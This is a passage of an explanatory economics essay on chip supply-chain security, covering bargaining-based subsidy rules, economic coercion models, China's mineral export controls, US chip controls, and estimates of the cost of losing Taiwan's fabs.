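V_peace + θ(V_conflict – V_peace).

V_peace is the welfare the country's people get from what they consume in peacetime, and V_conflict is what they would get in a conflict. The bracket is the change in welfare that a conflict would cause, which is normally negative. The weight θ (theta) is the adversary's bargaining strength, from 0 to 1. It was 0.5 in the example, so cutting the home country's losses by 20 won it 10 more of the prize. The full expression also includes the adversary's losses and the split of the prize after a conflict, but investment at home doesn't affect these in the simplest version of the model.

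The same expression can be written as (1 – θ)V_peace + θV_conflict. This is what a government would maximise if it ignored bargaining and believed that conflict had a probability of θ. So the government should invest as if there were a real chance of conflict, even though the two sides always make a deal in Kooi's basic model. Firms in that model invest as if θ were zero because they correctly expect peace, not because they are short-sighted.

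The subsidy that closes this gap is

s = θ(r_conflict/r_peace – 1).

Here r_peace is what a unit of productive capacity, such as a fab of a given size, earns in peacetime, and r_conflict is what it would earn in a conflict. The subsidy, s, is a fraction of peacetime earnings. Firms keep adding capacity until the last unit earns just enough in peacetime to justify its cost. The country benefits from those earnings and also gets θ times the extra amount the unit would be worth in a conflict. The subsidy pays the firm for that additional benefit.

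Suppose θ is 0.1 and a fab earns $100 million a year in peacetime but would earn $300 million in a conflict. The subsidy is a tenth of the extra $200 million, or $20 million, which is 20 per cent of peacetime earnings. With θ at 0.3 it would be 60 per cent. Because the result depends heavily on θ, which nobody knows how to measure, Kooi estimates only how sectors compare with one another. Kooi also allows for the possibility that the two countries never have to bargain, which lowers θ. A value of 0.1 could describe equally strong bargainers with a one-in-five chance of a confrontation.

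The rule uses earnings because, in a market that works well, they reflect how much an extra unit of capacity is worth to the country. Earnings rise sharply in a conflict if imports stop, buyers cannot do without the product and nobody else can quickly make more of it. Advanced chips meet all three conditions. Silicon Continent's *Trading with Bullies*, a blog post that explains Kooi's theory, contrasts them with corn. It also notes that no sector is strategic in itself, since the ratio depends on the conflict. In a trade dispute with the United States, Europe would be short of American processors, cloud services and aircraft engines, whereas a dispute with China would threaten other supplies. The rule would tax rather than subsidize a factory that depends on an adversary's cheap gas, because the factory would be worth less in a conflict.

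The rule also favours plants that can raise their output quickly. Murphy and Topel (2013), in *Some Basic Economics of National Security*, argue that the ability to scale up after the event is valuable when threats are highly uncertain. Kooi adds a reason to subsidise this ability. Suppose a product's price would double in a conflict. A flexible plant that could also double its output by hiring workers would have four times the sales, while a rigid plant that could produce only 19 per cent more would have about 2.4 times. In Kooi's model, equipment earns a fixed share of sales, so with θ at 0.1 the flexible plant should get a subsidy of 30 per cent and the rigid one 14 per cent. Ruhl also includes the ability to ramp up production among the things a resilient economy needs. Leading-edge fabs already run day and night, which makes them close to the rigid kind, so a country that wants more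 chips in a crisis needs to have the fabs beforehand.

Kooi also considers the case where bargaining can fail and lead to conflict. The best subsidy then shrinks as conflict becomes more likely, because bargaining power is valuable only when the two sides reach a deal. The heat-pump subsidy instead grows with the chance of a cut-off, since doubling that chance doubles the harm that the manufacturer ignores. Kooi argues that a country may need security policy even when the risk of war is low, because it may have made concessions to keep the risk low. Kooi therefore asks what Germany gave up in return for the Russian gas that kept flowing throughout the Cold War, a record that Germans used to cite in defense of relying on it.

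### Profits from a shortage

A sceptic can reply that firms already consider disruption, since they can profit from a shortage. An investor who expects the supply of Taiwanese chips to stop can build a fab in Arizona and charge whatever customers will pay once the shortage begins. If this works, the market will provide resilience without government help.

In the heat-pump example, an investor who spends an extra $30 per chip to produce at home needs to sell each chip for at least $600 above the usual price in a crisis, because a 5 per cent chance of earning $600 is worth $30. The manufacturer would lose only $300 without the chip, so it would not pay that much on its own account. But households without heating may pay much more for a heat pump, which lets the manufacturer pay more for the chip. If customers bear at least $300 of the $500 loss and can raise their bids accordingly, the chip's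 price can rise by $600 and the investor will build. If the loss falls mainly on laid-off installers, who have no use for a chip, the price will not rise enough for the investor to build.

This reply is often right for storable goods. Wright and Williams (1982), in *The Roles of Public and Private Storage in Managing Oil Import Disruptions*, argue that a government storing oil should account for what private traders also store. A trader who buys oil at $60 a barrel in the hope of selling it at $150 is protecting the country against a disruption. Public storage is justified only if something distorts the private market.

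Kooi points out, correctly it seems, that low expected returns alone don't show that markets provide too little security. People sometimes answer the sceptic by saying that security investments earn too little to interest business. Murphy and Topel argue that such investments are a form of insurance for society, and that the best ones may have very low expected returns. Silicon Continent cites Murphy and Topel to support the claim that society would accept those returns but businesses would not. Yet households buy fire insurance although they expect to pay in more than they get back, and private companies sell it to them. Investors may also accept a poor average return on an asset that pays out in a disaster, when they most need the money, but only if they believe they will be allowed to keep it.

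Even investors who expect to keep their profits may build too little. Leibovici and Santacreu (2023), in *Shortages of Critical Goods in a Global Economy*, model the shortage of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. High prices encourage producers to expand, but the owners cannot freely borrow the money they need and have most of their income tied to one business, so they expand less than would be best for the country. Prices abroad are also high, so producers export much of the extra output.

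The second problem limits what a subsidy can do. If the government in the model can only subsidise sales, it chooses a rate of about 12 per cent, and producers export most of the additional equipment. If it can also tax exports and subsidise imports, the best combination is a 28 per cent sales subsidy, a 25 per cent export tax and an 18 per cent import subsidy, and most households get more equipment. A country that subsidises fabs for use in an emergency may face the same problem, since foreign customers would also bid for the chips. The borrowing problem applies less well to big chipmakers, because intervention is justified in the model only if owners have not spread their risks, and these companies have many shareholders, who mostly own other things too.

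Competition before a supply cut-off may be a bigger obstacle for chip buyers. Companies that hedge too early risk losing market share to rivals with lower costs, according to the European Policy Centre's *The economics of economic security*. If the chance of a cut-off is 5 per cent each year, there is a 60 per cent chance of ten years without one. A manufacturer that paid $30 more per chip throughout that time could go out of business before a cut-off happened.

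### Price caps, requisition and rescue

The sceptic's investor must also consider what the government would do in a crisis. Suppose it would let the price of a chip rise by no more than $400. The expected reward for having a chip to sell is then 5 per cent of $400, or $20, which doesn't cover the extra $30. The investor therefore decides not to build, years before any official sets a price.

Thompson (1979), in *An Economic Basis for the "National Defense Argument" for Aiding Certain Industries*, argues that firms invest too little in defence industries because wartime price controls take away the profits that would have rewarded them, and that a peacetime subsidy can make up the difference. Wright and Williams make a similar argument about oil. They argue that public storage is justified by, among other distortions, a price ceiling that the government cannot rule out in future, and they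 show that such storage can substantially reduce the harm the ceiling does.

Investors have had plenty of reason to expect controls. The Cato Institute's *Let's Not Romanticize World War II Price Controls* says that governments largely signalled them in advance during the Second World War, and that requisitioning weakened the market's response in many sectors. President Truman was asking Congress for powers to fight rising prices even before the Korean War began. The Defense Production Act of 1950 included price controls like those of the previous war, as *The Anti-Inflation Defense Production Act* (2025) recounts.

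Politicians have continued to support price controls despite bad experiences with them. The Cato Institute's *Next Oil Shock* reports that almost everyone who studied the American oil-price rules of the 1970s thought they were a disaster, yet Congress nearly overrode the president's veto of a bill for standby controls in 1982. No American state had a law against price gouging (charging very high prices in an emergency) before 1979. By 2020, according to the Cato Institute's *Anti-Price Gouging Laws*, 37 states had laws that a national emergency would trigger.

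The evidence is weaker for chips than for petrol or face masks. Congress has since repealed the price-control power in the Defense Production Act, and the state laws mainly cover goods such as protective equipment, medicines and disinfectant. The public would probably be less angry at a chipmaker that charged Nvidia very high prices than at a pharmacist who did the same to pensioners. But in a war over Taiwan, hospitals, carmakers and the armed forces would compete for the same few chips, and it is hard to believe that a government would let them go to the highest bidder.

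A government can take away the reward for stockpiling chips without capping prices. Leibovici and Santacreu note that during the pandemic, the United States used the Defense Production Act to increase output of protective equipment and vaccines, and restricted how much of the extra output manufacturers could sell abroad. A company with a private stockpile of chips might likewise have to sell some of it to a weapons factory at the usual price. If the company expects this, it will keep a smaller stockpile.

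Rescues weaken the incentives of buyers rather than sellers. If the heat-pump manufacturer expects the government to cover $200 of its $300 loss, its expected loss falls from $15 to $5. It would then refuse to pay $10 more for a home-made chip, though it would have paid that without the prospect of a rescue. Large employers have the most reason to expect help, and their closure would do the most harm to other people.

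Hardly anyone would believe a government that promised never to cap prices, seize stocks or bail anyone out, because a later government could break the promise just when doing so was most popular. A believable promise would solve all of these problems for much less than subsidising fabs, but it would do nothing about the missing market for power. In Kooi's basic model the two sides always settle, so the shortage that the sceptic expects fabs to profit from never happens. The fab's owner gets only the peacetime price, while the country gets better terms.

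Not every vulnerable product is worth making at home. In *Precautionary Protectionism*, Traiberman and Rotemberg study a country whose costs, relative to those abroad, rise for any good it isn't currently making. That gives it a reason to keep some industries going in case a crisis increases demand for foreign goods. But the best policy in their model protects only industries that are already close to competitive, even if the crisis directly affects goods in which the country is further behind. Whether American chipmaking is close enough depends largely on how much more it costs to build and run a fab in the United States, which is disputed.

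## How does control of one input give a state power over others?

Economic coercion means threatening to cut trade or worsen its terms in order to change what another government or firm does. If the target gives in, supplies keep coming and the trade statistics show nothing unusual, even though the target may have dropped a law or stopped serving a customer.

Kooi's bargaining theory takes the adversary's policies as given. In practice, a state that sells an important input can encourage others to depend on it, and its customers can try to avoid that dependence.

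### Trade as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country loses its gains from trade when trade stops, so a partner that can stop it has some power over that country. He argued that Nazi Germany had exploited this before the war by deliberately dominating the trade of several small countries, which then found its demands hard to refuse. He advised small countries not to do too much of their trade with any one great power, and he designed an index of trade concentration that was the forerunner of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI).

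A large share of a smaller country's trade gives a state little power if that country can quickly find another partner. In many industries it can't, because its firms have sunk costs, meaning money they have already spent on serving the current partner and cannot recover. McLaren (1997) centres the argument of *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade* on these costs and complains that Hirschman never acknowledged their importance. That seems a little harsh, since Hirschman did note that New Zealand produced its butter for England and had hardly any other market for it.

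The judge in the title is Marjorie Bowker, who campaigned in retirement against Canada's 1988 free trade agreement with the United States. Either country could end the agreement with six months' notice, so its supporters said Canada could always leave. Bowker replied that the United States could also threaten to leave after Canadian firms had refitted their factories for American customers.

Suppose a Canadian manufacturer spends $10 million refitting a factory, which then earns $15 million from American customers but would earn only $2 million without them. The owner makes a $5 million profit. But Canada would now lose $13 million if its trade agreement with the United States ended. If the United States would lose nothing and the two governments are equally strong bargainers, Canada concedes half of that, $6.5 million, in an unrelated dispute. The owner keeps the profit, but Canada as a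 whole is $1.5 million worse off than if the factory had not been refitted.

In McLaren's model, workers must choose an industry before the governments settle their trade policy. If workers in a small country expect a deal with a large one, they all go into the export industry, and their government then enters the talks badly needing an agreement. The country can end up worse off than if everyone had expected a trade war, or even than if it had never traded. Ordinary gains from trade outweigh this effect if the two economies are different enough and consumers can easily substitute one good for another.

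According to *A note on bilateral trade agreements in the presence of irreversible investment*, a small country that specialises only partly can do better than it would without trade. McLaren's argument therefore supports keeping some production at home, but not giving up trade.

### Hubs in a network

Hirschman and McLaren considered pairs of countries, while *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) considers networks. Networks often grow so unevenly that most connections run through a few hubs. One of the paper's examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between the world's banks. A state can use a hub to watch what passes through it or to shut an opponent out. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

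Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions suited to using it. China had legal authority over its rare earths before it had such institutions. In 2010, after a Chinese fishing boat collided with a Japanese coast guard ship near disputed islands, China stopped rare-earth exports to Japan without announcing a ban. Japan, which bought over 90 per cent of its rare earths from China, released the boat's captain. But China had more than 100 producers at the time and could not prevent smuggling, according to *Chained to China*, a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress.

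By 2016 China had merged the producers into six, and in 2020 it passed an export control law. Export controls forbid selling a product abroad or require a licence to do so. The USCC points out that China can require foreign buyers to describe their supply chains when they apply for a licence. China can therefore both cut off buyers and learn where a future cut-off would hurt most, which are the two powers that Farrell and Newman describe.

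### Why scale creates gains and dependence

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant state, or hegemon, that controls an input used by firms in other countries. Each government first sets taxes and subsidies for its own firms. Then, before production begins, the hegemon makes demands and threatens to cut off any firm that refuses.

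A firm's inside option is what it earns with the input, before subtracting the cost of meeting the hegemon's demands. Its outside option is what it earns if it refuses those demands and loses the input. The difference between the two measures the hegemon's power over the firm, because the firm won't pay more to comply than it would lose by refusing.

The model's main example is a global payment system that competes with a smaller domestic one in each country. Suppose a country's banks earn 100 if they can use both and 60 if they can use only the domestic one. The hegemon can demand up to the difference, 40, in money or political favours. The numbers in the table are invented, but the ranking of the outcomes follows the model.

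| | Banks' earnings | Hegemon takes | Country keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coercion | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Coercion, and no country defends itself | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Every country bans the hegemon's system | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Hegemon promises to take only a fifth | 100 | 20 | 80 |

A payment system becomes more useful as more banks join it, much as a foundry improves by processing more wafers. So when the hegemon's system grows, its users gain more from staying in it (their inside option). They also have less to fall back on (their outside option), because the domestic system loses customers and becomes less useful. Economies of scale therefore make a single global system efficient but also dangerous to rely on, since users lose more if the hegemon cuts them off.

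The hegemon gains from pushing this process beyond the efficient point. It can demand that customers use less of their domestic alternative, or sell its product so cheaply that foreign rivals never reach a competitive scale. Clayton and colleagues suggest that a country like China may subsidise exports for this reason, though large exporters are usually advised to raise their prices. The USCC quotes President Xi Jinping saying in a 2020 speech that China must "tighten international production chains' dependence on China" to deter foreigners from cutting off China's supplies.

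### Why countries protect themselves too much

A government that expects the hegemon to take the whole gap cares only about the outside option, because that is all its country will keep. In the example, it can raise the outside option by banning the global system. All its banks then use the domestic system, which improves with the extra business, so their earnings without the global system rise from 60 to 70.

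Every government reasons the same way, so each country ends up with 70 when 100 was possible. Clayton and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, every country would be better off if the hegemon could not coerce anyone and nobody needed a defence. Each country that leaves the global system also makes it less useful to those that remain, which gives them another reason to leave. No government takes this harm to the others into account, so countries acting alone protect themselves too much.

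Complete separation is an extreme result that depends on the hegemon taking everything it can. In the general version of the model, governments use less of the hegemon's inputs but don't necessarily stop using them. The general version also implies that a government should not defend an industry where one firm's choices affect neither other firms' productivity nor the prices they face, which rules out many industries that might ask for help.

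Kooi's subsidy rule has no such condition, probably because of who does the bargaining. In Kooi's theory the government bargains for everyone, so a firm that adds capacity strengthens the government's position without being paid for it. In this model the hegemon threatens each firm separately, so a firm with a good alternative keeps the benefit of having one. Leading-edge chipmaking would justify some intervention under either theory, because experience and nearby suppliers matter so much.

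A hegemon also loses when its customers leave, so it may gain by limiting its own threats. If it promises to take only a fifth of the banks' earnings, each country keeps 80, which is more than the 70 it would get from a ban. The countries therefore stay, and the hegemon collects 20 from each instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues interpret bodies such as the World Trade Organization partly as promises of this kind. They think the recent rush towards economic security may reflect a weaker commitment to such rules in both China and the United States. In the model, the hegemon can bind itself, but a real one would be tempted to break its promise once everyone relied on its system.

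*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), by the same three economists, compares threats against firms with threats against governments. For example, the United States can try to stop ASML selling lithography machines to China by putting pressure on the company or on the Dutch government. Firms are easier targets in one respect, because each ignores how giving in weakens the others.

A hegemon that controls a mineral can use it to influence a dispute about something else, even when the firms whose behaviour it wants to change would lose little from being cut off. Suppose it wants a country's phone companies to give up a rival's equipment, which would cost them 30. Losing the mineral would cost them only 10, so they refuse. But if the same cut-off would cost the country's other firms 50, the hegemon can get its way by threatening the government with a total loss of 60, twice the cost of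 giving up the equipment.

### Why the last few per cent matter

A supplier's power rises faster than its market share. Economists often describe how easily buyers can switch between suppliers by a constant elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), with a higher value meaning that switching is easier. If a supplier with a share ω (omega) of the market disappears, the cost of obtaining the same useful amount of the input is multiplied by

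(1 – ω)^(–1/(σ – 1)).

When σ is 3, the exponent is –1/2, so losing a supplier with half the market multiplies the cost by 1/√0.5, or about 1.4. Losing one with 95 per cent multiplies it by 1/√0.05, or about 4.5.

| Share of the lost supplier | σ = 1.78 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 85% | 11 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 47 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

Clayton and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily buyers can switch suppliers, at 1.78 for financial services and 6 for everything else. As σ approaches 1, even a small supplier becomes indispensable. A chip that a carmaker cannot replace within a year has a σ close to 1, whatever its supplier's market share.

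When σ is 3, reducing a supplier's share from 95 to 85 per cent lowers the multiplier from 4.5 to 2.6. Reducing it from 60 to 50 per cent lowers the multiplier only from 1.6 to 1.4. Buyers therefore get much of their protection from the first alternative supplier, even if that supplier is small.

The paper's measure of power starts with this formula and then allows for domestic production. Suppose a country buys half its supply of an input at home, and switching between domestic and foreign producers is harder than switching among foreign ones. As in Clayton and colleagues, the elasticity between home and foreign supplies is half of σ, or 1.5. Losing a supplier with 50, 85 or 95 per cent of the country's imports then multiplies the input's overall cost by about 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8. If the input makes up 5 per cent of firms' spending on inputs, the paper's assumption about returns to scale implies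 that their profits fall by about 3, 8 or 12 per cent. Power still grows faster than market share, but much less steeply than under the simple formula.

Both calculations assume that buyers have time to adjust and can buy as much as they like from the remaining suppliers at the old price. These assumptions are reasonable when a hegemon threatens one small country. They would be badly wrong if the whole world lost Taiwan's fabs at once, because all buyers would be competing for the little supply that was left.

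Using 2019 trade data, Clayton and colleagues find that almost all of China's power comes from goods, while finance is an important source of American power. The United States and its allies often supply over 80 or 90 per cent of a country's imported financial services. But the main estimates combine all goods and non-financial services into one sector, so they cannot show chokepoints such as rare earths or accelerators.

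The paper concludes that a country can gain a lot of security by diversifying at a few chokepoints, with little loss of trade overall. Japan's experience supports this. After 2010 it spent ¥100 billion (about $1.2 billion) on foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes. The USCC says that China's share of Japan's rare-earth supply has fallen from over 90 per cent to 60 per cent. With σ at 3, that would halve the multiplier, from 3.2 to 1.6. But this took about 15 years, and Japan may still depend much more heavily on China for particular elements.

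### China's mineral controls

China has used its position in minerals mainly to answer American restrictions. The table follows the USCC's account of which measure provoked which.

| American measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, October 2022 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports, from August 2023 |
| Further chip controls, October 2023 | Licences for graphite exports, from December 2023 |
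| Further chip controls, December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, December 2024 |
| New tariffs, April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets, April 2025 |

The 2025 rare-earth licences threatened American production of cars, weapons and medical devices. The USCC says they also limited how the United States could respond, because it had to avoid further escalation. Dependence therefore does harm even when factories never run short of magnets.

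In October 2025 China announced its broadest controls so far. They covered five more rare earths and, for the first time, foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). After talks with the United States, China suspended the controls for a year, before most of them had taken effect. In the same deal, the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new rule that extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. This comes close to a threat working without being carried out, but each side made several concessions, so it is impossible to say how much of the outcome was due to the mineral controls alone.

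China has since renewed the truce for very short periods. On 9 November 2026 it extended its suspension of new rare earth controls to 10 January 2027 while it negotiated a wider trade deal (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026). The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is on hold until 27 January, although China still forbids sales to American military users (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026, in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper). Global Rift, a small newsletter, reports that the licences of April 2025 remain in force. Under Clayton and colleagues' theory, a two-month promise is too short to persuade a customer to stop looking for another supplier.

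The Nexperia dispute of 2025 involved much simpler products, basic car chips that often cost only a few cents each. Nexperia is a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, Wingtech. On 30 September the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's main decisions because it feared that Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers warned of stoppages, and Honda cut production in North America. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

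Carmakers could not quickly replace Nexperia's chips, even though other companies make similar ones, because they have to test a new part before they can use it. Market share would probably not have revealed this chokepoint. The USCC expects simple chips to become a greater weakness, because China is adding so much capacity that it may drive other producers out of business.

### American chip controls and China's response

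The United States began requiring licences for selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there, because the Dutch government has withheld the licence since 2019. In 2023, after American pressure, the Netherlands also began requiring licences for the best machines of the previous type.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the aim of these controls is to limit China's access to compute for advanced AI. If so, they are mostly denial rather than coercion. The United States has not offered to resume normal sales in return for a change in Chinese behaviour. A threat is useful only while the target still has something to lose, and a buyer that has already lost its supply has a strong reason to build a replacement.

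China is building its own AI chip industry, led by the electronics company Huawei. Huawei expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Huawei's output will provide as much compute as about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, while Nvidia's will match about 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

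CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a similar figure of 4 per cent for 2026, falling to 2 per cent in 2027 because Nvidia's output is growing faster than Huawei's. It gets these figures even though it assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027.

Controls on memory and chipmaking machines explain much of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its compute output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Without EUV machines, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips.

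China has compute beyond what Huawei produces. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total by the end of 2025. Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries. *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 at about 10 per cent, against 72 per cent for the United States.

The Chinese government has responded much as the theory predicts, by supporting a domestic alternative and steering buyers away from the foreign product. Tom's Hardware reports that the government was promoting Chinese chips while regulatory uncertainty held up shipments of Nvidia's H200, a more advanced chip than the H100. China had subsidised chipmaking for decades before 2022, so American controls are not the only cause, but they have probably made the effort more urgent and given Huawei customers who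 would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

Whether the United States should sell China more chips depends partly on what it wants. Selling makes sense if the goal is future leverage, which requires China to depend on American chips, but not if the goal is to limit China's compute. CFR warns that looser controls on the H200 could significantly erode the American lead in AI. The case for selling to gain leverage is weaker if the Chinese government won't let its companies become dependent again.

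### Concentration as an asset

Some researchers see the concentration of chipmaking as useful. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a plan for governments to use if they decide that further AI development is too dangerous. They would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track every new chip. Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" because inspectors would have only a few factories to watch. Export controls on chipmaking equipment would help keep it concentrated.

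The plan focuses on training because a finished model is much harder to control. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but they can run a copy on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted.

This conflicts less than it appears to with the advice to find a second supplier for everything, because inspectors need a short list of factories in cooperative countries, and those factories don't all have to be in Taiwan. A TSMC fab in Arizona gives inspectors one more site to visit, but its producer is already known. An independent Chinese supply chain would make the plan harder to enforce unless China joined the plan. Barnett hopes for an agreement between the two powers, but the controls that slow China's chip industry also give China a stronger motive to build its own supply chain, and they may do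 little to increase trust.

Control over chips may also become less useful even if the supply chain stays concentrated. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a model that takes 90,000 chips to train today would need 10,000 in two years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller groups of chips.

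## What would losing Taiwan's chips cost, and does dependence on them deter war?

A war or blockade that closed Taiwan's fabs would leave every chip buyer in the world short at once. Several groups have estimated the cost of such a loss, and their estimates help show how much is worth spending to protect against it. Some people also think the prospect of this loss deters war, in which case reducing dependence on Taiwan's chips could make war more likely.

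### The cost of a war or a blockade

In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year. That is 9.6 per cent of world output, a bigger loss than the Covid-19 pandemic or the financial crisis of 2007–09 caused. The estimate combines the effects of chip shortages, lost trade and falling financial markets.

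Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan would remove 62 per cent of the world's capacity to make cutting-edge logic chips, which process data rather than store it, and 31 per cent for less advanced ones. Miller's figure for the most advanced chips was higher, around 90 per cent, probably because Bloomberg counts a broader range. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China also stops exporting its own chips, and factories elsewhere run short of Taiwanese materials and packaging.

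Bloomberg Economics then assumes that industries using chips directly, such as electronics, machinery and vehicles, cut their output in line with the chip supply. It treats a chip as a "golden screw", a part without which production stops. It estimates the knock-on effects using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Metal producers, for example, sell less when carmakers stop building cars.

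| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output of advanced electronics | 60% | 75% outside China |
| Fall in output of other chip-using industries | 30% | 65% outside China |
| Trade between the United States and China | 50% tariffs | None |
| Fall in world GDP | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| Fall in American GDP | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| Fall in Chinese GDP | 8.9% | 11% |
| Fall in Taiwanese GDP | 12.5% | 40% (assumed) |

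South Korea would lose 23 per cent of its GDP in a war over Taiwan and Japan 14.7 per cent, because both make electronics and depend on ports near the fighting.

Bloomberg Economics does not say how much of the $10.6 trillion is due to chips, and its method makes that hard to work out. If an industry is short of chips and has also lost export orders, the model counts only the larger of the two effects. This sensibly avoids counting the same lost output twice, but it means the separate losses from chips and trade do not add up to the total.

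The blockade estimate comes closest to a chips-only figure, because Bloomberg Economics attributes the blockade's cost largely to chips. If world output is the same as in the war estimate, the blockade's 5.3 per cent fall is about $5.9 trillion. Industries that use chips directly produce almost $6 trillion a year, so cutting their output by 30 to 60 per cent would cost between $1.8 trillion and $3.6 trillion. The rest of the $5.9 trillion comes from their suppliers and customers, tariffs and financial markets.

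Other estimates for a blockade vary widely. Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, puts the loss at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8 per cent of world output. *Washington's Nightmare* (Lahiri, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report on a confidential study that the chip industry commissioned in 2022. The study estimated that output would fall by 11 per cent in the United States and 16 per cent in China. The American figure is more than three times Bloomberg's. The study warrants some caution because the industry was asking Congress for subsidies that year.

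A working paper from the US International Trade Commission, cited by the American technology think tank ITIF (2025), instead estimates the effect on prices. It found that a major disruption would raise the price of logic chips in the United States by 59 per cent. As with gallium, a higher price does far less harm than a missing part. A 59 per cent rise on $500 of logic chips adds about $300, or 1 per cent, to the cost of a $30,000 car, whereas a carmaker with no chips cannot finish the car. Much of the disagreement over the cost of losing Taiwan's chips is therefore about whether buyers could still get the right chips by paying more.

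### Who would lose most

An October 2026 study by Daniel Carey of Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. It traces chips through input-output tables to model two scenarios: a Taiwan shock and a break in trade links (decoupling).

Tracing matters because firms buy many of their chips inside other products. Suppose a washing-machine maker spends $2 on chips for every $100 of output. It also spends $20 on control panels, whose makers spend 15 per cent of their revenue on chips, which adds another $3. Each $100 of output therefore depends on $5 of chips. Repeating this for every industry, through every tier of suppliers, shows how far a country's output relies on chips. Statistics often group chips with computers and other electronics, which makes the result less precise. The OECD's *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*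 uses newer tables that separate them.

In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, China's loss of 8.9 per cent is 2.8 times America's 3.2 per cent, almost the same ratio as Epoch AI's. China probably loses more because it assembles so much of the world's electronics. In Bloomberg's war scenario the ratio falls to 1.7, partly because China keeps its own chips for its factories. Oxford Economics' *Measuring cross-country exposure to China-Taiwan tensions* (2024) ranks technologically advanced economies and Taiwan's neighbours as the most vulnerable, which fits the large Korean and Japanese losses.

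These ratios cover whole economies, not AI chips alone. American developers get nearly all their accelerators from TSMC, while SMIC makes Huawei's in China. So China could lose more output than the United States while losing a smaller share of its supply of new AI chips.

The country with the smaller loss may also be less willing to bear it. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through their responses to an imagined crisis. RAND, an American research institute, ran it with people from the executive branch, Congress and industries that use chips. In one version China tried to unify with Taiwan peacefully, and in another it met resistance. The United States gained no advantage in either. Supporting Taiwanese resistance risked economic turbulence too long and widespread to be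 politically sustainable in the United States, and anything the players did to replace the lost chips was likely to lower output in the long run.

A tabletop exercise cannot measure losses, and the result depends heavily on the scenario and the players. The more reliable finding is that most players did not realise how interdependent the chip supply chain was, or how much time and money a replacement would take. The exercise also took place before TSMC began production in Arizona.

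Through peaceful unification, China might gain control of the fabs without damaging them, and then decide who gets the chips. Bloomberg Economics did not model unification in its cost estimates, but it notes that the United States might respond by extending its export controls to Taiwan.

RAND's researchers conclude that the side better able to withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips has the advantage, much as Kooi's theory predicts. On Epoch AI's figures, that side should be the United States. But the players' experience suggests that a smaller economic loss may not give a country the advantage if its public won't tolerate it.

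### What the estimates leave out

Bloomberg's proportional cuts leave out rationing, which would direct scarce chips to the most valuable uses. Suppose a country has 100 identical chips. Half go into medical scanners worth $1,000 each and half into toys worth $100 each, for a total of $55,000. If the country loses half the chips and both industries shrink by half, it loses $27,500. If the scanner makers get all the remaining chips, it loses only the toys, worth $5,000. In practice, a chip designed for a toy will not run a scanner, so rationing would reduce the loss by less. Foundries could still prioritize the most urgent orders, at least on production lines that can make more than one kind of chip.

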